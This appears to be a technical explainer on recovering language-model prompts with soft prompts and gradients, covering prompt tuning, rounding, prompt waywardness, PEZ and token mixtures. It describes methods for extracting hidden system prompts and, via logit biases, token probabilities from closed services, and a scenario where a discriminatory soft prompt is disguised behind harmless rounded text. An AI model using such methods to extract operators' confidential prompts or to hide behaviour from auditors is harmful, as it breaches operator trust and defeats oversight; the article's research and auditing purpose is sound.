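# Recovering text prompts from language models with soft prompts and gradients

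## Soft prompts, hard prompts and what recovery means

A language model continues text. Whatever it receives before it starts to write is its prompt, such as a question, a set of instructions or a few worked examples. Prompt recovery is the reverse task of finding a prompt that accounts for the model's responses, or for numbers from inside the model. Someone may want to recover the hidden system prompt of a commercial service (standing instructions that the operator puts before the user's words), or the unknown instructions that another model followed when it wrote a training dataset. They may also be looking for a suspected trigger, a phrase that switches on behaviour which somebody deliberately hid in the model.

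Only people with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, can replace the prompt with a short sequence of adjustable vectors, tune those vectors until the model behaves in the chosen way, and then try to convert them into words. How well this works depends on the conversion and on what the searcher accepts as success.

### From text to vectors

Before a model runs, a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation gives an example in which "Hello world" becomes the two numbers 15496 and 995. With a space in front, the first number becomes 18435, because the tokeniser counts a leading space as part of the word. Recovering the exact prompt therefore includes recovering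 details such as a leading space.

Each number then picks out a row of the embedding matrix, a table that holds one vector for every token. In the standard GPT-2, each row is 768 numbers long and the table has about 38.6 million entries. After the lookup, the model does only arithmetic on vectors, which works for any vector of the right length, even one that isn't in the table. The Hugging Face software has an input called `inputs_embeds` that lets the user supply vectors directly and skip the lookup.

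A hard prompt consists of real tokens, so anyone can type it into a chat window. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors that may take any value, so it can't be written as text, and only someone who can feed vectors to the model can use it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering*, call the corresponding search spaces discrete and continuous, and add a hybrid space where a search adjusts both tokens and vectors together.

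### Prompt tuning

Soft prompts came into use as a cheap way to adapt large models. Retraining a model for a new task means storing another full copy of it. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, left the weights frozen and trained only an addition to the input. Their method needs a set of examples, each a query x with a desired response y, and it starts from a soft prompt z of k vectors with d dimensions, where d is the width of the embedding matrix. The loop, which Lester and Constant (2022), in *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts*, set out in plain language, goes like this:

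1. Look up the embeddings of the n tokens in the query, which gives an n × d matrix, and put the k rows of z in front of it.
2. Run the model on the combined (k + n) × d matrix and note the probability that it assigns to the desired response.
3. Take the negative logarithm of that probability as the loss.
4. Work backwards through the network to find the gradient: for every number in z, how much a small change would raise or lower the loss.
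5. Move z a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and change nothing else.

In its simplest form, each pass replaces z with z − η∇L(z), where L is the loss, ∇L(z) is its gradient and η is the step size.

Lester and colleagues ran 30,000 such steps per task on T5, a family of Google models. In the version with 11 billion weights, each soft prompt vector has 4,096 adjustable numbers, so a prompt of five vectors has 20,480. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight English comprehension tasks, prompt tuning at that model size, with the default 100 vectors, matched the scores of retraining every weight. The largest model gave strong results with a single vector, while most of the smaller models needed more than one to do well and gained little beyond 20.

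That last result gives a sense of how much more information a soft position can hold than a hard one. A hard position in GPT-2 has 50,257 possible values, so it holds less than 16 bits. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) describes storing 1,568 tokens in one vector and recovering them.

Every hard prompt is also a soft prompt, one whose vectors are all rows of the embedding matrix. The best soft prompt of a given length therefore fits a set of examples at least as well as the best hard prompt of that length. Li and Liang give the same ordering in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) and rank tuning vectors at every layer higher still, which worked better in their tests than tuning the input vectors alone. This freedom is a drawback for recovery, because gradient descent can find a soft prompt that produces behaviour no text of the same length can produce. Even the best possible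 conversion to text of that length then loses some of the behaviour.

Soft prompts also have limits. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) tested them on a predictor trained on flips of coins with random biases. No soft prompt could adapt the predictor optimally to a mixture of two coins, although soft prompts did consistently improve its predictions.

### The recovery objective

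Recovery uses the same machinery for a different purpose. Suppose that a model answered queries x under a prompt s⋆ which the searcher has never seen, and that the searcher has the queries, the responses y and a copy of the model. A natural candidate for s⋆ is the prompt that makes the responses least surprising. Write p(y | x, s) for the probability that the model assigns to response y when it receives prompt s and query x. The recovery objective is to choose the s that minimises

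L(s) = E[−log p(y | x, s)]

where E is the average over the queries and over the responses that the model produces under s⋆. This quantity is the expected negative log-likelihood (NLL), and lower is better.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show in a few lines what the minimum means. Add log p(y | x, s⋆) inside the average and subtract it again:

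L(s) = E[−log p(y | x, s⋆)] + E[log p(y | x, s⋆) − log p(y | x, s)]

The left-hand average is the entropy of the responses: how unpredictable they remain even to someone who knows the true prompt. It does not contain s, so no choice of s can alter it. The right-hand average is by definition a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Hence

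L(s) = constant + KL( p(· | x, s⋆) ‖ p(· | x, s) ), averaged over the queries x.

KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The true prompt brings it to zero, so no other prompt can have a lower loss. Another prompt could tie only by giving every response exactly the same probability as the true prompt does. Hu and colleagues show that such ties have probability zero over the random initial weights. Their proof extends an earlier one that a model's internal states identify its input.

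Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, had reached the same objective through maximum-likelihood estimation. They sample documents from a model under the true prompt and look for the prompt that makes those documents most likely. A searcher can reduce the distance to s⋆ without knowing s⋆, because only the constant in the formula requires it.

Because of the same constant, the loss alone doesn't show how close a prompt is to the true one. Hu and colleagues tested the objective on number sequences that a model wrote after being instructed to love a particular animal. The true prompt had a loss of 0.410 on these data, and an empty prompt had a loss of 0.523. The difference of 0.113 estimates the KL divergence between the model's output distributions under the two prompts. Someone without the true prompt would know only the 0.523 and couldn't tell how much a better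 prompt would lower it.

The proof also assumes unlimited data, with responses drawn from the model's full distribution. Real datasets are finite, and their makers often sample only from the likelier tokens or filter the results. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) studied the effect of finite data using models that predict binary sequences, a setting small enough to score every possible prompt. It found a flat region of prompts around the best one, with KL divergences almost as close to zero. The prompt that best fitted the sampled data was usually the true optimum when prompts had at most five symbols, but it moved further from the optimum when longer prompts were allowed.

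Longer candidate prompts generally require more evidence. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that the number of examples enough to guarantee that a prompt's fit carries over to new data grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length.

### The size of the search space

One could in principle score every string and keep the best, but this would take far too long. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, strings of twenty tokens. Scoring a billion billion of them every second would take about 10⁷⁶ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds.

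Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a hard prompt of reasonable length reaches a given loss is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. They start from 3-SAT, the standard logic problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once, and build a model and a task for which a suitable prompt exists exactly when the conditions can all hold. The result holds even for a single query and answer. But it concerns the worst case and uses models built for the proof, so methods may still do well on the models and prompts people actually use.

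Gradient descent can search an enormous space without trying every point, because at each step it calculates which small change would improve the result and makes that change. Tokens can't be changed by small amounts, since there is no token partway between "cat" and "dog". The embedding space does have points between them, so we can run gradient descent there and convert the result to text afterwards.

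Converting a soft prompt into text is a separate problem. Lester and colleagues looked up the token nearest to each tuned vector and found words that were related to the task but did not form a readable sentence. Other methods keep the search close to real tokens throughout, or have the model itself put the soft prompt into words, which is called verbalisation.

### Three goals

"Recovering the prompt" can mean three different things, and a method that does well at one may fail at the others.

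| Goal | What counts as success | Suitable measures |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string | The same tokens in the same order | Exact match; token F1 or BLEU for partial credit |
| Same effect | The model responds as it did under the true prompt | KL divergence; NLL on responses held back from the search; how often a target behaviour appears |
| Same meaning | A reader would take it for the same instruction | Similarity of text embeddings; whether the text names the trait in question |

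Token F1 measures the overlap between two sets of tokens, and BLEU measures the overlap of short runs of words. A text embedding is a single vector that a separate model computes for a whole passage, so that passages with related content get similar vectors.

An auditor looking for a trigger may need the exact string, because a similar string may not set off the behavior. Someone who wants to know what a dataset will teach a model needs only the meaning. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) defines success by a prompt's effect, accepting any prompt whose responses stay within a chosen tolerance of an observed response. Many prompts can meet that condition, which is useful for some purposes. For example, an operator who wants to block an undesirable response would like to know all the prompts that lead to it.

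Different measures of prompt recovery can give very different results for the same methods. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of recovering prompts from Llama-2 Chat, an open model from Meta, one using the model's written responses and the other its token probabilities. They scored 90.2 and 93.6 out of 100, respectively, on similarity of text embeddings, but 0% and 23.4% on exact match. Guesses by GPT-3.5 still scored 77.9 on similarity even though they shared few tokens with the true prompts.

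Prompts with similar meanings can also have different effects on a model. One prompt that Melamed and colleagues tried to recover was "Describe the star formation process." After seeing 100 documents generated from that prompt, GPT-4 proposed "What leads to the creation of new stars?" Most readers would consider this nearly the same request, yet its KL divergence from the true prompt was 16.3. A garbled string from a gradient-guided search had a divergence of only 4.4.

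The uniqueness proof links the three goals only when the KL divergence is exactly zero, in which case the recovered prompt is the exact string and therefore has the same meaning. A low but nonzero divergence guarantees neither, so researchers have to report more than the loss. Hu and colleagues, for instance, report the loss on held-out data, how often the recovered prompt induces the trait, whether its text names the trait, and how fluent the text is.

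### Levels of access

White-box access means having the model's weights. With them, a searcher can compute gradients to tune a soft prompt, and can calculate the internal states that any candidate text would produce. This access does not by itself provide evidence about the prompt. An auditor may have the weights and only a file of responses to explain, as in the objective above. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, reconstructing private training text from the gradients that participants share while they train a model together. The gradients are the evidence in that problem, whereas in prompt recovery the searcher computes them as a tool.

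Internal states from the run in question, meaning the vectors the network computed between the input and the output, are much stronger evidence than responses. In principle, these states and the model's weights are enough to reconstruct the exact input.

The next level down is access to token probabilities. At each position a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and some services disclose some or all of these probabilities. Morris and colleagues trained an inverse model, which predicts the prompt from another model's output, using the probabilities for a single next token. It recovered 27% of test prompts exactly from the 7-billion-weight Llama-2. Much of the information is in the probabilities of unlikely tokens, which are small but still shift with the wording of text many words back. Nazir, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly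 Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the probabilities from several successive steps. They trained their inverse model on 16 steps, and its recovery scores rose by 5 to 27 points when they gave it 32.

With text-only access, the searcher can only send text and read the reply. Suhail and colleagues work with this level of access. They train an inverse model from scratch on text that the target model generates, with the tokens in reverse order, so the inverse model learns to predict the previous token instead of the next one.

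Black-box access can mean seeing only text or also seeing token probabilities, but users who see only text can sometimes work out the probabilities. When Morris and colleagues wrote, services typically let users add a bias to the score of a chosen token. The smallest bias that makes a token the model's top choice shows how far its score was below the top score. Searching for that bias for every token recovers all the probabilities from text replies. This takes one query per token for each bit of precision, or 512,000 queries for 32,000 tokens at 16 bits.

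## Rounding a soft prompt to the nearest tokens

The simplest way to turn a soft prompt into text is rounding, which replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest. Write zᵢ for the vector at position i and e(v) for the embedding of token v. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, measure nearness by the dot product, so the rounded text has at position i the token

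tᵢ = argmax over v of zᵢ · e(v)

Lester and colleagues instead used cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of the vectors. The proofs below use Euclidean distance. Because ‖z − e‖² = ‖z‖² − 2 z·e + ‖e‖², the dot product, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance are guaranteed to pick the same token only if all token embeddings have the same length.

Rounding is fast and needs no data because it only compares each vector with the rows of the embedding matrix. It never runs the model, so it doesn't check whether the resulting text behaves like the soft prompt.

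### A toy example

Take a vocabulary of two tokens whose embeddings are the single numbers 0 and 1, a prompt of two positions, and the loss

L(z) = (z₁ + z₂ − 0.9)²

Gradient descent from (0, 0) raises both numbers equally, because the loss depends only on their sum, and it stops at (0.45, 0.45), where the loss is zero. Both numbers are closer to 0 than to 1, so the soft prompt rounds to (0, 0). There are only four possible texts, so we can check them all:

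| Text | Distance from (0.45, 0.45) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| (1, 1) | 0.78 | 1.21 |

The nearest text has 81 times the loss of the best one. Rounding handles each position separately, and 0 is the better choice for each one alone. But the two errors of −0.45 add up to −0.9. At (1, 0) the errors are larger overall, +0.55 and −0.45, but they almost cancel. In a real prompt, a token's effect also depends on the other tokens, in far more complicated ways.

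The rounded text also depends on where the search starts. Every point on the line z₁ + z₂ = 0.9 has zero loss, and gradient descent stops at the point on that line closest to its start. From (1, 0) it goes to (0.95, −0.05), which rounds back to (1, 0). From (0, 0) it goes to (0.45, 0.45), which rounds back to (0, 0). Even the worst text, (1, 1), has good soft prompts that round to it, such as (0.51, 0.51), which has a loss of about 0.014.

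### Prompt waywardness

Khashabi and colleagues proposed that language models behave like this in general. For any chosen text, however irrelevant, they expected to find a soft prompt that rounds to that text and performs a given task almost as well as the best soft prompt of the same length. They named this prompt waywardness. To find such soft prompts, they added a term to the usual loss:

L′(z) = L(z) + γ · (1/k) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − e(tᵢ)‖²

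Here t₁ to tₖ are the tokens of the chosen text, and the sum runs over the k positions. The number γ sets how strongly the added term pulls the soft prompt towards the text. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary prompt tuning. A very large γ would keep the vectors too close to the text and ruin their accuracy. Most of the experiments used γ = 0.01.

The researchers used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights. They chose five classification datasets and 62 target texts unrelated to those datasets. Of these texts, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from the Pile, a large training corpus for language models. For every pairing of dataset and text, they ran 2,000 training steps with each of three random seeds, starting from the embeddings of the target text. The comparison prompts had the same length and starting point, but training did not push them to stay close to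 the text.

| Dataset | Task | Accuracy without the pull | Accuracy with it | Relative drop | Word overlap with target (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Film reviews, two sentiment classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 | Film reviews, five sentiment classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| AGNews | Topic of a news item | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subj | Subjective or objective sentence | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
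| TREC | Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

An overlap of 94% usually means that one word is different. One soft prompt sorted news items with 89.2% accuracy but rounded exactly to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another, for SST-5, rounded to a line of C++ code. TREC was the exception, perhaps because good soft prompts for it are hard to learn. When a word did change, the new word sometimes revealed the task. For example, after training on SST-5, a sentence ending in "passive sheep" rounded to one ending in "terrible sheep", and "terrible" is a natural label for a bad review.

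The method failed on very short texts. With a target of four tokens, the overlap stayed below 60%, probably because so few vectors can't both do the task and stay close to the text. With 14 or more tokens, the overlap was nearly complete and the loss of accuracy was small. The method worked better on larger models. On SST-2, the relative drop in accuracy was 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and 0.2% for the largest, with 1.5 billion.

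Khashabi and colleagues also wrote five correct descriptions of the task for each dataset and used them as targets. The average drop in accuracy was about 1.5%, whether the target was a correct description or a line of code. If nearby words had much to do with what a soft prompt does, the correct descriptions should have caused a smaller drop.

These experiments did not test prompt recovery, because no hidden prompt had produced the labels. In recovery, the true prompt has the lowest loss given unlimited data, but a search through soft prompts can stop at any point where the loss is nearly as low. The experiments suggest that such points can lie near almost any text. If so, a low loss for the soft prompt is not evidence that the tokens nearest to it are the right ones.

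Requiring the rounded text to be fluent doesn't solve this. Khashabi and colleagues point out that if a search rewards a soft prompt for its performance and the rounded text for its fluency, both scores can be high while the text is irrelevant. They also describe how a company could exploit this by selling a soft prompt that ranks job applicants and discriminates against a minority, then reassuring its customers by showing them the harmless text to which it rounds.

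### The region around each token

Rounding divides the embedding space into one region per token and maps every vector in a region to that token. Khashabi and colleagues prove that, for any true distance metric, each region contains infinitely many vectors. Let r be the distance from a token's embedding to the nearest other embedding. By the triangle inequality, any vector less than r/2 from the token's embedding is more than r/2 from every other embedding, so the token's region contains at least the ball of radius r/2 around its embedding.

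The proof has exceptions when the nearest token is chosen by dot product, which isn't a true distance. If a token's embedding is a weighted average of other tokens' embeddings, its dot product with a vector can never exceed all of theirs, so the token has no region of its own. The experiments used the dot product and still found high overlaps, which suggests that this rarely matters in practice.

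For a text of k tokens, each of the k vectors can move within its own region without changing the rounded text. A vector in GPT-2 Large has 1,280 numbers, so a 14-token text has 17,920 numbers to adjust. The regions may be small, but the vectors pass through every layer, and Khashabi and colleagues argue that this depth lets small input differences produce very different output behaviour. Their larger models had both more layers and longer vectors, so the experiment on model size can't separate the effect of depth from that of vector length.

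Such a region doesn't necessarily contain a good soft prompt. Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025), in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, tested this on three models that generate images, detect objects in them or classify them. They trained 4,800 vectors to stand for 40 visual concepts. Each vector started at the embedding of some word and had to stay within a set fraction of the distance r from it. Performance stopped improving once the limit reached 0.5r, the radius in the proof, so these vectors still rounded to the words they started from. Starting from an unrelated word worked as well as starting from the concept's name. One vector closest to "cat" made the image generator Stable Diffusion draw a vase.

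Trabucco and colleagues also truncated Stable Diffusion's text encoder at different layers. With only the early layers, a vector that started at "strawberry" and was trained to produce sombreros still produced strawberries. It produced sombreros only when the later layers were included, which supports the explanation based on depth.

### Where ordinary soft prompts lie

Wayward prompts are arguably contrived. Khashabi and colleagues started each search at a misleading text and penalised the soft prompt for moving away from it. Their results show that misleading soft prompts exist, but ordinary prompt tuning has no such penalty and might end up near meaningful words.

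Early evidence was mixed. Lester and colleagues found that the five tokens nearest to a tuned vector usually had related meanings. Prompts for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, often had "science", "technology" and "engineering" nearby, and about a fifth of the questions were about nature or science. In *WARP* (2021), the tokens nearest to the learned prompts were mostly word fragments and symbols. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, rounded 100-vector prompts for BoolQ and got long strings of mostly Romanian words in which "yes" kept recurring. They add that rounding loses all of the soft prompt's performance gain. So rounding may reveal the topic of the data or the possible answers, but nothing that would work as an instruction.

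The token a soft-prompt vector rounds to seems to depend more on where the vector started than on the task. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, trained soft prompts of 256 vectors to give a model the skills of a further-trained version of it. In each of six models, 84% to 100% of the vectors still rounded to the token they had started from. Yet in five of the six, the median vector had turned at least 70 degrees away from that token (a cosine of 0.25 to 0.34). The old token can remain the nearest after such a large turn because most directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other.

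In the sixth model, a version of GPT-OSS, the vectors hardly changed direction (cosine 0.999). Yet its soft prompt for mathematics closed 86.8% of the KL divergence gap between the model and the better-trained version, while the random starting prompt closed 2%. As in the toy example, rounding returns roughly the text that training started from, which has almost none of the soft prompt's effect.

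The starting point can also explain cases where rounding seems to work. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026), a learned token that makes a model answer in French has "French" as its nearest neighbour, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5, but it started as the average of the embeddings in a written instruction. Another learned token, which combines two instructions, started at zero, and training kept it perpendicular to the others. Its nearest neighbours have cosine similarities of only 0.09 to 0.10.

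*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* reports similarly low cosines. The nearest tokens to a soft prompt trained to make answers concise are "London" and unrelated Bengali, Chinese and Korean words, all at about 0.09. Rounding always returns some token, even when none is close, so the cosine is worth checking as well as the word.

In *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) found that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language, and concluded that comparing the two directly may be misleading. This fits with the results of Zhang and colleagues, since a vector can be far from all real text and still be closest to the token it started from.

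In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often the numbers in such vectors fall outside the range found among real tokens. Their language model, Mancelle-3B, has a separate channel through which an operator can make its replies express a chosen concept. They trained groups of four soft tokens to remove that concept from the replies. Each token in this model has the usual input embedding and 14 "value embeddings", which enter the network at other layers. In the trained soft tokens, only 0.8% of the numbers in the input embeddings lay outside the real-token range, compared with 36% to 43% in the value embeddings.

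Castillo and colleagues then restricted the soft tokens in stages, using 20 concepts. The table shows the share of the concept's strength that remained, so a low figure means the soft tokens worked.

| What training could change | Share of the concept that survived |
|---|---|
| All 15 vectors | 29% |
| Only the input embedding, with the other vectors calculated from it | 77% |
| Only the weights in a mixture of real tokens | 90% |
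| The same mixtures, each replaced by its heaviest token | 99% |

Most of the soft tokens' effect came from vectors that no real token has, and replacing the soft tokens with real ones removed the effect. However, most models have no value embeddings. The input embeddings, which are comparable to an ordinary soft prompt, stayed almost entirely within the normal range. The result therefore only partly supports Bailey and colleagues. The mixtures also had little effect to begin with, so there was little for rounding to remove.

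At least one paper is a clear exception. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) uses a soft prompt to adapt a model that handles both images and text, and replacing each trained vector with its nearest text token kept most of the improvement. In the best-performing setup, the query already named the objects to detect, so the soft prompt had to supply only general instructions, which may be easier to put into real tokens than a whole task. The overall evidence is that ordinary soft prompts often, but not always, round to uninformative text without anyone intending it, and the only way to tell is to run the model on the rounded text.

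### Readability and performance

Patel and colleagues distinguish two goals for a rounded prompt. It should be faithful, meaning that the text captures what the soft prompt does, and scrutable, meaning that a person can understand it. A wayward prompt can round to clear English and still be unfaithful. One of their proposed measures of faithfulness is the distance between the soft prompt and its rounded text, but a wayward prompt lies close to its text even though it performs an unrelated task. Their other measures avoid this problem by comparing the model's outputs or its task performance under the two prompts.

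They measured scrutability by perplexity, the exponential of the average NLL per token, under GPT-2 XL. Ordinary text has much lower perplexity than a random string. They planned to add a perplexity penalty to PEZ, a method that repeatedly rounds the prompt during the search. But in their test on BoolQ, PEZ reached only 38% accuracy, the same as with no prompt, while a soft prompt reached 62%, so they dropped the plan.

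Their evidence of a trade-off therefore comes from RLPrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to write hard prompts and involves no soft prompt. These are the results for five-token prompts that make DistilGPT-2, a small model, classify film reviews as positive or negative:

| Weight on accuracy | Weight on low perplexity | Accuracy | Sample prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 81% | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
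| 1 | 0.01 | 71% | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | Site Style Set Style : |

The bottom row shows only that a search that ignores accuracy performs at chance. The drop from 81% to 71% matters more, because the search lost ten points of accuracy and still didn't produce a prompt that anyone could understand. With 15 tokens, accuracy fell from 78% to 69%, and the sample prompt became a list of repeated words such as "Site" and "Manager". Repetition is easy to predict, so it lowers perplexity without adding meaning.

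These results show only that lowering perplexity hurt performance in one small model, not that readability and performance conflict in general. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity may be a poor proxy for human understanding. They also raise the possibility that a soft prompt has no meaningful reading as a prompt. Verbalisation approaches that question by having a model describe the soft prompt instead of looking up its nearest tokens.

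## Optimising a prompt while keeping it close to real tokens

A search that tunes a soft prompt freely and rounds it to real tokens only at the end never tests the rounded text. One remedy is to round at every step, so that the model always runs on real tokens. Another is relaxation, which replaces the free vectors with weighted mixtures of tokens and pushes each mixture towards a single token. Researchers developed these methods mostly for classification, image generation or attacks on models, but the same methods can minimise the recovery objective.

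### PEZ

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, introduced a method called PEZ. It keeps a continuous copy of the prompt, which is an ordinary soft prompt, but runs the model only on the rounded version:

1. Start the continuous copy P at the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens.
2. Replace each vector in P with the nearest token embedding. This gives the rounded prompt P′.
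3. Run the model on P′ with a batch of examples and compute the loss.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss at P′.
5. Apply that gradient to the continuous copy: P ← P − γ∇L(P′), where γ is the step size.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a set number of times, then round P and return the result.

Step 5 is an approximation because it updates P using the gradient measured at P′. This shortcut is called a straight-through estimator, and it leaves the rounding out of the gradient calculation.

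The toy loss (z₁ + z₂ − 0.9)², with tokens 0 and 1, shows how this helps. Suppose the continuous copy is at (0.45, 0.30), which rounds to (0, 0) and has a loss of 0.81 there. The gradient at (0, 0) is 2 × (0 − 0.9) = −1.8 for both numbers. With a step size of 0.1, both numbers in the continuous copy rise by 0.18, to (0.63, 0.48). That rounds to (1, 0), which has a loss of 0.01, the lowest of any text.

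But the copy doesn't stay there. At (1, 0) the gradient is 0.2, so each further step lowers both numbers by 0.02. After seven steps the copy is at (0.49, 0.34) and rounds to (0, 0) again. The next step takes it to (0.67, 0.52), which rounds to (1, 1), the worst text, and the one after that returns it to (0.45, 0.30), where it began. The search repeats this ten-step cycle indefinitely, so a run of 3,000 steps would end on (0, 0). The published algorithm returns the last prompt, so it is safer to also record the loss of each rounded prompt and keep the best one.

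The starting point also matters. From (0.45, 0.45), PEZ never finds (1, 0), because both numbers always receive the same gradient and cross 0.5 together. This is one reason to run the search several times from different random tokens.

### The debt to quantised networks

Wen and colleagues adapted the idea from the training of neural networks with quantised weights, which may take only a few values, such as −1 and +1. Rounding the weights after each gradient step and continuing from the rounded values works poorly, because a typical step is too small to carry a weight to the next permitted value, so the rounding undoes it. Later methods, such as BinaryConnect (2015), also keep a precise copy of every weight. They compute the gradient using the rounded weights but apply it to the precise copy, where small changes can add up. This produces more accurate networks.

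Earlier prompt optimisers had the same problem with small steps. FluentPrompt and a variant of AutoPrompt round after every step and discard the unrounded vectors. On the toy loss, a step size of 0.1 moves the search from (0, 0) to (0.18, 0.18), which rounds back to (0, 0), so the search never leaves that point. In tests with images, both methods did little better than a random prompt at small step sizes, whereas PEZ worked with step sizes from 0.001 to 100.

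### Finding prompts for images

The main experiment with PEZ used CLIP, a model that converts images and texts into vectors in such a way that an image and a fitting caption get similar vectors. Wen and colleagues looked for a prompt P whose text vector f(P) was as close as possible to the vector g(x) of a given image x. The loss was

L(P, x) = 1 − cos(f(P), g(x))

They took 100 images from each of four collections and ran 3,000 steps per image to find eight tokens. They gave those tokens to the image generator Stable Diffusion and used a larger CLIP model to measure how similar the new image was to the original. The table shows the average similarity (higher is better).

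| Method | Tokens | LAION (web images) | MS COCO (photographs) | Celeb-A (portraits) | Lexica.art (AI art) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.677 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| PEZ, best of five starts | 8 | 0.705 | 0.692 | 0.614 | 0.722 |
| FluentPrompt | 8 | 0.688 | 0.671 | 0.583 | 0.702 |
| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |
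| Soft prompt | 8 | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |

CLIP Interrogator writes a caption with a separate captioning model, then adds phrases from a bank of more than 100,000. PEZ nearly matched it on LAION with about a tenth of the tokens and no captioning model or phrase bank. PEZ's lead over FluentPrompt was much smaller, at 0.006 to 0.019, so the continuous copy seems to make the search more dependable across step sizes without improving the best result by much.

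The soft prompt scored far below PEZ and FluentPrompt on all four collections, even though the researchers tuned it on a CLIP model with the same text encoder as Stable Diffusion. This is probably because CLIP's score depends on one vector for the whole text, while Stable Diffusion uses the vectors at every position. A soft prompt's unconstrained vectors can raise the score without making the rest of the encoder's output resemble that of any real text. Using real tokens limits this problem but doesn't prevent it. As prompts grew longer, the CLIP loss kept falling, but the generated images stopped improving at about 16 tokens.

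Most of these images had no true prompt to recover, but the recovered text often identified the subject. For a picture of a camp under the night sky, it included "milkyway" and "campfire" among unrelated words.

Wen and colleagues also ran a test with known prompts, in which they optimised short prompts to match the text encoder's vector for a longer one and measured how similar the resulting images were. One long prompt described a cat with an energy drink and listed about a dozen style terms. Its shortest replacement was "fanart cat drink", which keeps the subject and a hint of the style. Because the aim was to shorten the prompt while keeping its meaning and effect, the test doesn't show how well PEZ would recover the full text.

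### Language tasks and transfer between models

PEZ lost more performance on language tasks. Wen and colleagues used it to find ten tokens to put in front of each input, so that GPT-2 Large would classify reviews and news items. The model also received a fixed template, such as "It was", to complete with a label. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

| Dataset | Template only | FluentPrompt | PEZ | Soft prompt |
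|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 80.8 | 88.3 | 88.1 | 93.4 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 58.3 | 74.6 | 77.1 | 92.8 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | not given | 87.4 | 87.7 | 94.7 |

On SST-2 and AGNews, PEZ improved on the bare template by a little over half as much as the soft prompt did. It clearly beat FluentPrompt only on AGNews.

The gap between hard and soft prompts was smaller when data were scarce. With only two AGNews examples per class and three tokens to choose, PEZ reached 70.9% and a soft prompt 74.9%. With four examples per class, they reached 74.2% and 79.9%. Some hard prompts included a plausible source for the text, such as "BBC" or "Brian blog".

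A hard prompt can also be used on a different model, whereas a soft prompt fits only models with the same vector length, and even then the vectors may not mean the same thing. Wen and colleagues tried the five best SST-2 prompts from GPT-2 Large on four larger models. The prompts from searches that also rewarded fluency beat the bare template by about 5 to 14 percentage points. The largest gain was on Meta's open model OPT-6.7B, where accuracy rose from 58.7% to 72.4%. FluentPrompt's best prompts reached only 61.7% on that model.

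This suggests that someone trying to recover a prompt from a closed model could search on an open model and test the results on the closed one. But the experiment shows only that useful prompts can transfer between models. A search on a different model may still lead away from the original text.

### Mixtures of tokens

PEZ calculates its gradient only at real prompts, so it has no information about how the loss changes between them. Relaxation lets the search pass through the points in between. It gives every token v in the vocabulary a weight w(v) at each position, and the model receives the weighted average of the embeddings:

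e(w) = Σ w(v) e(v), with w(v) ≥ 0 and Σ w(v) = 1

The set of weights that satisfy these two conditions is called the probability simplex. With three tokens, it is a triangle whose corners represent the tokens. When one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the average is the embedding of a real token. The weights can change gradually, so gradient descent can optimise them.

Giving every vocabulary token a weight at each of twenty positions takes about a million numbers in the standard GPT-2, compared with 15,360 for a soft prompt of the same length. But the weights rank the tokens at each position, so the searcher can pick the token with the largest weight without measuring distances.

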